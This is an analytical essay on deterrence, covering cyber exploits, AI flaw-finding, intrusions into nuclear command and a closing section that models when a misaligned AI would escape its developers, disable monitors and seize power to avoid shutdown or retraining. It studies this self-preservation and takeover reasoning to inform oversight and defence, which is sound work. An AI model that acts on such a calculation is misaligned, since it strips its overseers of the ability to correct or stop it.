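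The disagreement over how often exploits are rediscovered matters less to a government deciding when to attack than to one deciding whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw. Suppose that rediscovery is the only way to lose an unused exploit, that using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, and that the stakes range from 1 to 6. The government then does best to attack when the stakes are at least 3, whether the yearly rate of rediscovery is 5.7 or 20 per cent. The rate matters more when deciding whether to tell the manufacturer because the government's own citizens use the software too, and at 20 per cent an enemy is much more likely to find the flaw and use it against them.

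### What has AI changed?

These measurements date from when people did most of the searching for flaws. By October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. A few months later, AI models that anyone can download could find and confirm them. The number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived in widely used code for ten years or more also became several times more frequent. A government counting on long-lived exploits would want these old flaws to stay hidden.

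The best evidence on how disclosure affects attackers comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American technology firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive work. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the two groups. The firms with the model more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese and Russian firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.

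The fall in the share does not show that attackers lost weapons they already had, because the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, for example, the share is 1.4 per cent, and it falls to about 0.6 per cent if defenders disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14. Mosk's results fit his suggestion that defenders found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, which would leave attackers fewer to find later. But neither the count nor the share includes a government's unused exploits, because catalogues of exploited flaws list only those that someone has caught in use.

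By a rough calculation, an unused exploit may have lost about a fifth of its value. By June 2026 the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws as in 2025. If they had found secret flaws at four times the old rate, rediscovery would have risen from 5.7 per cent a year to about 23. With the same assumptions as before, the value of an exploit would fall from 6.9 to 5.6 and the best threshold from 3 to 2. A state that showed the exploit would lose 3.9 instead of 5.9 if the target then removed the flaw. A state that expects to lose its exploit soon has less reason to hide it, but also less reason to hold it back in a minor dispute. The real effect could be larger, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will probably find the same flaws.

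It could also be smaller, because finding a flaw is only the first step. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Lbath and colleagues compared more than 300,000 public records of flaws from the past decade and found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix, or from disclosure to attack. They also cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines in large organisations. Nobody knows whether AI will eventually run out of flaws to find. Earlier researchers found fewer flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of checking, but saw no clear decline in other mature software, and programmers keep writing new code.

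*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset in which the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The drop partly reflects rounding, since a flaw that attackers exploit on the day of disclosure counts as zero. Also, if the years refer to disclosure, a flaw from 2025 could not have shown a delay of 771 days by July 2026, when the dataset ended. The decline began well before AI agents could develop exploits, and *Certifying Ghosts* does not claim that AI caused it.

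AI may also shorten the useful life of some countries' cyber weapons more than others'. If American companies find flaws in their own software faster than Chinese companies do, Chinese exploits against American software will stop working sooner than American exploits against Chinese software. The advantage is limited, because much of the world runs American software and benefits from the same patches, and Chinese firms have their own capable models. Mosk also found that independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code moved much of their effort to other companies' products.

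### Known flaws that keep working

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, thinks academics exaggerate how quickly cyber weapons lose their value once disclosed. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, affected over 15 billion devices. The developers needed about two weeks to fix it, and nearly a year later roughly a quarter of downloads of the software still contained the flaw. The exploit EternalBlue, which was used in two worldwide malware outbreaks in 2017, still worked on more than a million machines two years later. Healey also cites a RAND analysis of 5.2 million attempted attacks, in which 66 per cent of the exploits used flaws at least five years old.

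*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains why a cyber weapon can remain useful even after an attack reveals it. The victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw and work out how the exploit functions, and then someone has to write and install a patch. Until then, the attacker can use the weapon again on the same target or others. A designer can prolong this period by making the weapon harder to analyse.

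Healey thinks defenders usually overtake attackers only one or two weeks after a patch appears, and that attackers regain the lead after six or seven months, when some organisations still have not installed it. A disclosed exploit may therefore remain a threat for long enough to matter in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

His figures describe the whole internet, however, and a state that wants to deter a rival has to threaten systems the rival's leaders value, which they will presumably patch first. The RAND figure counts attempts, and many attempts against old flaws fail. Healey accepts that disclosure hurts the attacker most when the target is a single department or company, though he adds that even the US State Department needed days or weeks to expel Russian intruders in 2014. He expects states to prefer displays that affect thousands of organisations at once. In 2020 investigators found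 that Russian intruders had entered many American networks through the software company SolarWinds, and three months later the government could say only that it had "largely" removed them.

Governments also differ in how much they depend on secrecy. According to the Atlantic Council, American agencies favour expensive, stealthy zero-days, while China extends the life of its exploits partly by using flaws that are already public, so it loses less when a flaw is disclosed. Zero-days are a small part of the problem. Google counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that known flaws and slow patching remain central to attacks on companies.

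### Burning one exploit to hint at others

*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes a way for a state to benefit from the fact that an exploit loses its value once disclosed. The state privately tells its rival about a zero-day in the rival's own systems, along with its demands. The rival can then patch the flaw, but it has reason to think that the state has other exploits at least as harmful and cares enough about the dispute to give one up. Disclosing an exploit that could black out a city suggests more interest in the dispute than disclosing one that could block a database. Because the message is private, the rival can give in without public embarrassment.

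The argument depends on whether a state with few exploits would lose too much by burning one. Suppose that each exploit has an even chance of working in a war and that one success is enough. A state with one exploit has a 50 per cent chance of success, which falls to zero if it burns that exploit. A state with four has a 94 per cent chance, which falls to 88 if it burns one. The first state loses eight times as much, so the rival can reasonably infer that a state that burns an exploit has more. But a state with only one exploit may burn it as a bluff if it is desperate enough.

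Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge other problems with revealing a cyber weapon. Several weapons may rely on the same flaw, so a state may lose more than it intended. The rival may also misunderstand why the state revealed the weapon. And few governments would give up something vital to avoid a blackout. Taiwan, they write, "isn't likely to surrender its sovereignty under threat of a train derailment". A state would also be foolish to reveal a way into a rival's nuclear command system, because the rival might do more than patch the flaw.

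AI could make disclosure a weaker signal of resolve. If a model can find a new exploit in an afternoon, a state gives up little by disclosing one. Disclosure may still be good evidence that the state can find more, but the rival can use a similar model to look for them.

### Volt Typhoon

Sometimes the target makes the disclosure. In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government revealed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American infrastructure operators, including some on Guam, which hosts important US bases. In February 2024 American agencies said the hackers had penetrated communications, energy, transport and water systems and had been in some networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. The hackers relied heavily on stolen passwords and tools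 already on the computers, so a single patch could not remove them.

China publicly denied responsibility. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Though their remarks were indirect, most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

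If the Americans understood correctly, China used the discovery of its intrusions to send a warning it had not planned. The hackers had taken great care to stay hidden, and the intrusions could not deter anyone while they were secret. Once the Americans found them, China had already lost much of the benefit of secrecy and could gain something by hinting at its purpose. War on the Rocks suggests that attacks on American information systems, together with new weapons for keeping US forces at a distance, might deter Washington from aiding its allies in the region.

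The evidence that China intended this is weak. It consists of a newspaper's account of ambiguous remarks at one meeting, and the officials may have been trying to justify an operation that had embarrassed them. There is also no public evidence that the discovery made American leaders less willing to defend Taiwan. The discovery did prompt them to search for the intruders and remove them. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hundreds of hijacked routers that the hackers used to hide their traffic.

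But American officials cannot be certain that they have found every intrusion. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to allow for the possibility that some remain, and China can maintain that doubt without revealing any more of them.

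## What happens when one side can secretly disable the other's nuclear forces?

American officials have found Chinese intruders in power and water systems, so a president can allow for them. He could not allow for hackers who had reached the system that carries his nuclear orders without being noticed. He would go into a crisis believing his deterrent worked, while his rival knew it might not. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this difference in knowledge could lead rational governments into a nuclear war that neither would have risked if both had known the facts.

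### Breaking into nuclear command

A nuclear command system includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the headquarters where leaders decide, the forces themselves, and the communications that connect them. An intruder might blind the sensors, block genuine orders, send false ones, or interfere with launch and guidance. Lindsay (2019) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a rival has reason to break in to gather intelligence in peacetime and to weaken the enemy's nuclear forces in wartime.

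Whether such an attack would work is secret, so Gartzke and Lindsay rely partly on accidents as evidence. The North American air defence command has received false warnings of missile launches because of faulty components, loose circuits and a training tape that someone loaded into the live system by mistake. Someone could presumably cause such errors on purpose. But the officers on duty caught these errors, and an attacker would also have to avoid detection while preparing. The evidence that governments want this ability is somewhat better, and includes CANOPY WING, the American programme to interfere with Soviet command.

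Disabling a command system achieves little by itself, because the victim will restore it and prepare for an attack. The attacker has to destroy the weapons while the victim cannot launch them, and it will probably get only one chance.

### Why can't the attacker say so?

A government loses little by showing its nuclear weapons, because an enemy that knows all about them can still lose its capital to one missile that gets through. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the Soviet Union, which was secretive about nearly everything else, paraded its missiles and let American satellites photograph its bases. They think this openness helped keep the peace, because private information about strength is a cause of war. Gartzke and Lindsay probably overstate how open the Soviets were, given Khrushchev's boasts about his rockets and the long silence about Perimeter. Still, each superpower came to know that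 the other could destroy it.

If an attacker proves it can disable a command system, the target can fix the vulnerability, but without proof the threat sounds like a bluff. Other secret capabilities have the same problem, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem in this setting. The attacker might gladly reveal its advantage if the target could promise not to act on the information, but nobody would believe such a promise. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States what its navy could do, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

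### A crisis step by step

Suppose a large state and a small state, both with nuclear weapons, dispute a territory. The territory is worth 10 to the large state and 20 to the small one, and either would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Each can mobilise or put forces on alert, which raises the risk of war, and whichever gives way loses the territory. A state that expects its opponent to give way will hold on until the total risk of war reaches G / (G + L), the threshold in the basic inequality, where G is the territory's value to that state and L is what it would lose in a war.

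(The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Gartzke and Lindsay.) The crisis could then go as follows.

1. At first both deterrents work. The large state will accept a risk of up to 10/110, or about 9 per cent, and the small state up to 20/120, or about 17 per cent. Both can work this out, so the large state does not press its claim.
2. The large state secretly breaks into the small state's command system. It now expects to stop nearly all the missiles and thinks a war would cost it only 10. Its limit rises to 10/20, or 50 per cent.
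3. The large state presses its claim. It knows that the small state's limit is 17 per cent and expects it to give way by then.
4. The small state mobilises. It thinks the large state's limit is still 9 per cent, and expects to win by holding on a little longer.
5. The risk passes 9 per cent and the large state has not given way. The small state may suspect that something is wrong, but an opponent that was bluffing, or that simply cared more about the territory than it had seemed to, would behave in the same way.
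6. If the small state holds on until it reaches its own limit, the two have run a 17 per cent risk of nuclear war. Without the intrusion, the large state would have given way at the start. If both had known about an intrusion that the small state could not repair, the small state would have had good reason to give way instead.

Gartzke and Lindsay label this outcome "war", which is a stronger claim than the example supports. A careful government might back down at step 5, when its opponent's confidence should make it suspicious. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is strongest for a crisis that moves too quickly for the government to reconsider.

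*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, turns the argument of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* into a formal game of chicken in which one or both players may have a hidden way to stop the other's missiles before launch. If both states in the example had this ability, the small state's limit would rise to 20/30, or 67 per cent. Each would expect the other to back down before the risk reached 20 per cent, but the risk could reach 50 per cent before the large state backed down.

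### What if the victim finds out?

Gartzke and Lindsay consider whether there is an intrusion, whether the target detects one, and whether it can repair the damage. The outcomes in the table are theirs, and the percentages come from the example.

| Situation | Large state's limit | What the small state thinks that limit is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion and no suspicion | 9% | 9% | Deterrence |
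| Intrusion, but the small state is unaware | 50% | 9% | War |
| The small state finds an intrusion it cannot repair | 50% | 50% | It gives way, or fires while it can |
| The small state wrongly believes there is an intrusion it cannot repair | 9% | 50% | It gives way to a bluff, or fires while it can |
| The small state repairs a real or imagined intrusion | 9% | 9% | Growing hostility |

Many analysts worry most that a government will discover the intrusion and launch its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but think that learning the balance of power is worse than it believed might equally persuade a government to compromise. A government unaware of the intrusion has no such reason to be careful. Repairing the intrusion restores the balance of power, but relations remain damaged because the target has learned that its rival was preparing to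 disarm it.

They expect unnoticed intrusions to be most likely between unequal states, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger has skilled hackers and the weaker has poor defences. The stronger state is also most tempted to intrude in such cases. Against a rival with only a few dozen warheads, the United States might save all its cities by disabling the rival's command system if deterrence fails. But preparing to do this makes deterrence more likely to fail.

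Allies can make matters worse. A country that relies on a nuclear protector may take risks it would avoid if it knew someone had compromised the protector's forces. If the protector is the one that can secretly disable its rival's forces, its confidence may frighten its allies because it cannot tell them the reason for it.

### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame to study how people use such an advantage. The 580 players formed 115 teams at eleven locations, such as the US Naval War College, Stanford University, and sites in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. The players included students, naval officers, diplomats and nuclear specialists, and 71 per cent were American.

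Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades Our State and considers using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had only an exploit, which would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some had only a vulnerability, which would probably let Other State do the same to them. Some had both, and some had neither. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and the players then explained their choices in a survey.

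| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 per cent of those with an exploit, but only 9 per cent used them.

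If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. A result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. The difference in alerts in the first scenario is much weaker evidence, because 41 per cent against 28 per cent is only about twelve teams against eight.

Teams also often used the exploit as a weapon in its own right. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system. One planned to follow the cyberattack with conventional strikes on the weapons and then "compel Other Country to surrender".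 Many players said they thought hacking was less likely than other options to escalate the crisis.

Among players who had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player mentioned "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". But several teams tried to solve the problem by letting junior commanders or machines launch the weapons. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Some of these teams, unlike the Soviet Union, planned to tell the enemy about these arrangements.

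### Does the game support the theory?

The game supports Gartzke and Lindsay's claim that a secret exploit makes its owner bolder, and suggests that the owner will be too bold. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and assume they could repair the vulnerability, even though the researchers had told them it was unclear how.

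The researchers told the vulnerable teams about their weakness, so the game does not test the claim about the unaware victim. These teams were like a small state that has found an intrusion it cannot repair. They mostly held back, which fits Gartzke and Lindsay's view that such a discovery can lead to compromise and counts against the fear that it leads straight to a nuclear first strike. A much weaker state might react differently. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) suggests that it would take little to push North Korea into striking first. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a pre-emptive strike if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

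The teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability are the closest match for an unaware victim, since they also believed their weapons worked. None of them used nuclear weapons. But the game had no live opponent and each team made only one plan per scenario, so it cannot show whether such a team would have refused to back down against a confident rival until a war began.

Other limits affect how far the results apply. The researchers deliberately gave players a more powerful exploit than a real state is likely to have, so that a weak exploit could not explain a null result. Both states were equally strong, whereas under the theory the danger is greatest between unequal states. Every team was defending its own territory, which gave it a reason to stand firm regardless of its briefing. The players also faced none of the real consequences of a nuclear war.

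### What could governments do?

Telling the rival about the exploit would remove the danger, but the exploit's owner has little reason to do it. In the example, suppose the large state keeps quiet and the small state holds to its limit. The large state then wins the territory five times in six and loses 10 in a war the sixth time, for an average gain of 6.7. If it reveals the intrusion and the small state repairs the damage, the large state has to back down and gains nothing. The small state would then gain 20 instead of losing an average of 17, but it cannot ask for information it doesn't know exists.

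Secrecy looks worse to an owner who doubts the exploit. If the exploit works only half the time, the large state would lose 55 on average in a war. It would then lose 0.8 on average by keeping quiet and standing firm, so it would do better to give way. Players in the wargame would probably have missed this, because they trusted the exploit too much.

**Hinting** has a precedent in American disclosures about submarine tracking in the 1980s. A reputation for hacking may work similarly. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence when the public learned about Stuxnet and Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency secrets, though officials had wanted neither to happen. But a state with no exploit can drop the same hints. A rival that believes such hints may fire first or let a computer decide when to launch. An agreement that the weaker side accepts under this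 pressure may last only until that side fixes the weakness.

A government that **renounces such operations** will struggle to convince its rival. An inspector can count missiles but cannot confirm that a government has no hidden access to a foreign network. A government also has to study its rival's command system to know what to avoid, and the rival may mistake this spying for preparation for an attack. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* still urges nuclear states to begin work on verifiable arms control, because defences alone will not remove the cause of the problem. Schneider and colleagues doubt that states will easily accept a norm of restraint, because the players in their game used the exploit so eagerly.

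Lindsay, in *Digital Strangelove*, thinks it may be entirely reasonable for a government to keep a secret means of disabling an adversary's nuclear forces in case deterrence fails. He asks only that its leaders weigh the risk deliberately. This is difficult because few people are allowed to know about these operations. Gartzke and Lindsay want the president and the secretary of defense to understand and approve each one.

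A state can **harden its own command system** without anyone else's consent. It can add spare communication channels, isolate the most critical parts, and use varied equipment so that one flaw does not affect everything. Russia reportedly still used punch cards for some nuclear functions, which would be hard for a modern hacker to reach.

Defences do not have to be perfect. In the example, the large state goes back to giving way first once it thinks the exploit has less than about a 56 per cent chance of working, because its average loss from a war would then exceed 50 and its limit would fall below 17 per cent. But the large state has to know about the improvements, or it may go on relying on an exploit that has become unreliable. Governments should also avoid automatic launch, which several wargame teams chose, because it makes an exploit less useful but raises the risk of launching by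 accident.

### AI in nuclear command

In a 2026 article, Schneider revisits the question by examining how governments build their networks. An attacker can be most confident of disabling a system that runs through a few central points, and that confidence tempts it to strike deliberately. A network with many small connections is harder to disable but also harder to understand, which makes accidents more likely. Where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

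AI software that combines data from many sensors can work around the loss of a few and discard false readings, so hacking one satellite achieves less than it used to. But the data then passes through a small number of processing centres. Schneider thinks the greatest danger is an intruder who alters the data at one of these centres instead of shutting it down. The operators may not understand how the software reaches its conclusions, and if they discover even a small manipulation, they may stop trusting any of it. She bases this argument on network theory and does not test it with new experiments.

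CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from 2023 that have some bearing on the question. Experienced national security officials and experts received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategies. The games did not vary whether one side had secretly disabled the other's weapons. In a more recent study by Kenneth Payne, AI models played the leaders in nuclear crises. An article in War on the Rocks praises the study's design but says commentators have drawn sweeping conclusions from it in both directions. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames with human players, to show how AI influences the people who make these decisions.

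AI that finds software flaws could also create a danger that Gartzke and Lindsay did not consider. Suppose the small state uses it to check its command software and fixes the flaw in a routine update, without ever noticing the intruder. The large state may not find out, because testing the exploit could reveal it. The large state would then still accept a 50 per cent risk of war, believing that it would lose 10 in a war when it would once again lose 100.

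## Can a misaligned AI be deterred at all?

The governments discussed so far could lose their cities, their armies and their leaders' lives, but a misaligned AI may have none of these to lose. Whether anyone could deter it from seizing power depends on what it wants and what it expects to happen if it doesn't try.

### The AI's decision

Suppose an AI system works for a company whose goals it does not share. It could copy itself to computers that the company does not control, disable the people and programs that watch it, and try to become too powerful to stop. Success is worth 1 to it. Failure is worth 0, because the company would then shut it down or retrain it. If it carries on working instead, it expects a value v somewhere in between, since it may get part of what it wants peacefully. If it puts its chance of success at p, an attempt is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or simply p. It therefore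 tries if

p > v.

This is the basic inequality on a different scale. The AI would gain 1 − v by succeeding and lose v by failing, and the chance of an effective response, q, is 1 − p.

If p is 0.4 and v is 0.3, the AI tries. People could change its mind in any of the following ways.

| Change | Value of trying | Value of not trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Punishment: failure is worth −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
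| Denial: p falls to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| A better peaceful option: v rises to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |

Punishment is the hardest of these to arrange. An AI whose attempt fails already loses everything it would have got by behaving, so a further punishment has to leave it worse off than getting nothing. If an AI wants only to prove as many theorems as possible, the worst people can do is shut it down so that it proves no more. They could threaten something worse only if the AI cared what happened to it, or wanted to prevent something they could bring about.

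An AI is hard to deter when its peaceful option is poor. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, it might value that option at v = 0.01, and a 2 per cent chance of success would then be enough to make an attempt worthwhile. It is in the position of Schelling's man who will die whatever he does. The developers could raise v by promising to keep the AI running or to give it some resources for its own ends, but only if it believed them.

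### Which AI systems would make this calculation?

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets out the conditions an AI must meet before it faces the choice of whether to seize power. It must be able to make and compare plans, its behaviour must follow from a plan it sticks to, and seizing power must be among the options it considers. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to benefit from hacking into more computers.

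These conditions also make deterrence possible. An AI that seeks power because it has worked out that power would be useful can also work out that an attempt to gain it would fail. A system that broke its restrictions through some quirk of training, without comparing outcomes, might ignore any threat, leaving only the restrictions to stop it. Carlsmith expects planning systems to be the norm, because companies want AI that can carry out long projects on its own.

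He complains that writers on AI risk often jump from the claim that power would be useful to an AI to the claim that it will try to seize it. The AI has to weigh four things:

- **Satisfaction:** how good its best peaceful option is, which is v.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

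His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of escaping with $10 million and living on the run, and otherwise goes to prison. If, for illustration, she values prison at 0, escape at 1 and her present job at 0.45, the theft has an expected value of 0.5, so she goes ahead. If she dislikes lying and stealing enough to take 0.1 off that, the theft is worth 0.4 and she keeps her job.

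An inhibition can stop someone without any threat. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects AI safety to need both methods. An AI with some scruples and a tolerable peaceful option would need less deterring than one with neither.

Threats do little to deter an AI that can take over easily. If its chance of success, p, is 0.99, even a punishment of −9 leaves an attempt worth 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, so the AI tries unless v, the value of not trying, is higher than 0.90. It can also choose among many routes and take one that its inhibitions allow. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have this much power if progress were extremely fast. He doesn't think it is certain, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them as guards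 if those systems did not join it.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier post on the same ideas, objected that a takeover can be easy without being rational. The commenter's values differ from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered the commenter. But people leave each other alone partly because they need each other's work and dislike violence, and an AI may have neither reason. The comparison shows that v can be high even for the stronger side, but does little to show that it will be high for a misaligned AI.

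### The Los Alamos objection

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, are more pessimistic. They write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence "might not make sense" against a powerful AI outside human control.

They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. But an AI able to threaten a state would presumably perceive threats and weigh costs at least as well as a government does. It might care about different costs, but they describe it as "self-preserving", and a system that wants to keep running has something to lose. Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would usually need to keep running to achieve its goals.

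They also expect sanctions, legal liability and even military force to lose their effect once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. This is their strongest argument. Bombing a data centre would destroy one copy and do little harm to the others. Denial also becomes harder, because people have to defend against every copy they can't reach. But the argument applies to an AI that has already escaped. While its developers still control its computers, they can shut it down, and they need to deter it from escaping. Even an escaped AI might hold back from an open attack if it still depended on chips and electricity that people produce.

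Finally, they say that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce such an AI. Nobody could retaliate after a successful takeover, so the threat can only apply to a failed one. That threat is unusually credible because, unlike Kahn's president, people would have good reason to carry it out: shutting down an AI that had just tried to overpower them would protect them. But for the threat to work, they would also have to leave a well-behaved AI running, and developers routinely retire and retrain their systems. If the AI expects the same treatment either way, the threat gives it no reason to behave.

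Generous and colleagues recommend disciplined monitoring, stronger operational security, and having teams and resources ready in case an AI escapes. These measures would all reduce an AI's chance of success. If the AI expected them to work, they would amount to deterrence by denial, and the argument about retaliation does not apply to that kind of deterrence.

### What defeats punishment, and what defeats denial?

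| Situation | Punishment | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cares only about a goal that shutdown already defeats | Adds nothing to shutdown | Can work |
| Its developers will replace it soon anyway | Works only if it is worse than shutdown | Works only if success looks almost impossible |
| Nobody can trace a failed attempt to it | Fails | Weak, because it can try again |
| It has copies out of reach | Weak | Has to hold against every copy |
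| It overestimates its chances | Works only if severe | Fails until it learns better |
| It can take over easily | Fails | Fails |

Being untraceable might seem to matter only for punishment. In a passage about human attackers, Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons so hard to trace that aggressors no longer fear getting caught. But denial also depends on catching the attacker. Let d be the chance that the developers trace a failed attempt to the AI. If they do not, it goes back to work and still expects v. It now tries if

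p > d × v / (1 − (1 − d) × v).

With v at 0.5, an AI that is sure it would be caught if its attack failed needs more than a 50 per cent chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. If d, the chance of being caught after a failed attack, is only 0.1, it needs about 9 per cent. A defence that blocks an attack without identifying the attacker therefore does much less to discourage the next one than a defence that does both.

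### Is confrontation inevitable?

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a self-interested artificial general intelligence (AGI) would turn on the people who control it. He derives the value of cooperating instead of assuming it.

The AI earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it runs. A unit one period later is worth only γ to it, a number below 1, so a higher γ means a more patient AI. If it cooperates, people shut it down in each period with probability h. (Saklakov calls this probability p.) If it confronts them, it gives up one period's reward, pays a cost C, and then runs for ever. The two choices are worth

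cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ × (1 − h))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and h at 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI and confronting is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of confronting, so the AI confronts if C is below 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and h at 10 per cent, it confronts only if C is below about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, it does not confront even if h is 50 per cent, because it cares too little about the future that confronting would secure.

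Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing from a confrontation, and both sides know this, the authority will not trust it, and Saklakov concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists. Peace is possible if the AI would lose from a confrontation.

The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so it cannot show whether denial would deter an AI. Saklakov remarks that institutional controls might be so extensive that the AI would know it would fail. If the model is extended to include failure, with C at zero, γ at 0.99, and immediate shutdown after a failed attempt, an attempt is worth p × 99, where p is again the AI's chance of success.

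| Chance of shutdown per period if it cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | It never tries |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |

The last column is v, measured against the 99 that success would bring. An AI that is likely to be switched off whatever it does will accept poor odds of success, while one that expects to keep running needs very good odds. Saklakov keeps h fixed however the AI behaves, but developers could shut down only systems that misbehave. That would keep v high for a well-behaved AI, and an AI that tried and failed would still lose a lot.

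The assumption that the AI is certain to succeed is also a problem in the game with the human authority, where shutting the AI down first works even though the AI supposedly cannot lose, so the outcome depends on who moves first. There is a real danger that each side will strike because it expects the other to, and Ellsberg's critical risk measured the same fear between the superpowers. But the result shows only that conflict follows when an AI can win with losses it would accept and everyone knows it, and not every misaligned AI will necessarily be in that position.

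### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments offer some evidence of how existing AI systems respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

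In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and announced what they would do. Each then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios had a deadline.

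Nuclear threats usually did not make an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and 18 per cent of the time after actual nuclear use. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of the study, describes the 95 per cent as threats of nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

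GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. This fits the inequality, because a player that is certain to lose by waiting has a v of zero. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

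To represent accidents, the simulation also replaced some nuclear-level moves at random with harsher ones. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, this happened 46 times, and the published totals count the harsher moves as if the models had chosen them. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with these accidents. Accidents may also have hidden some retreats, because the simulation could replace a milder action that a model had chosen.

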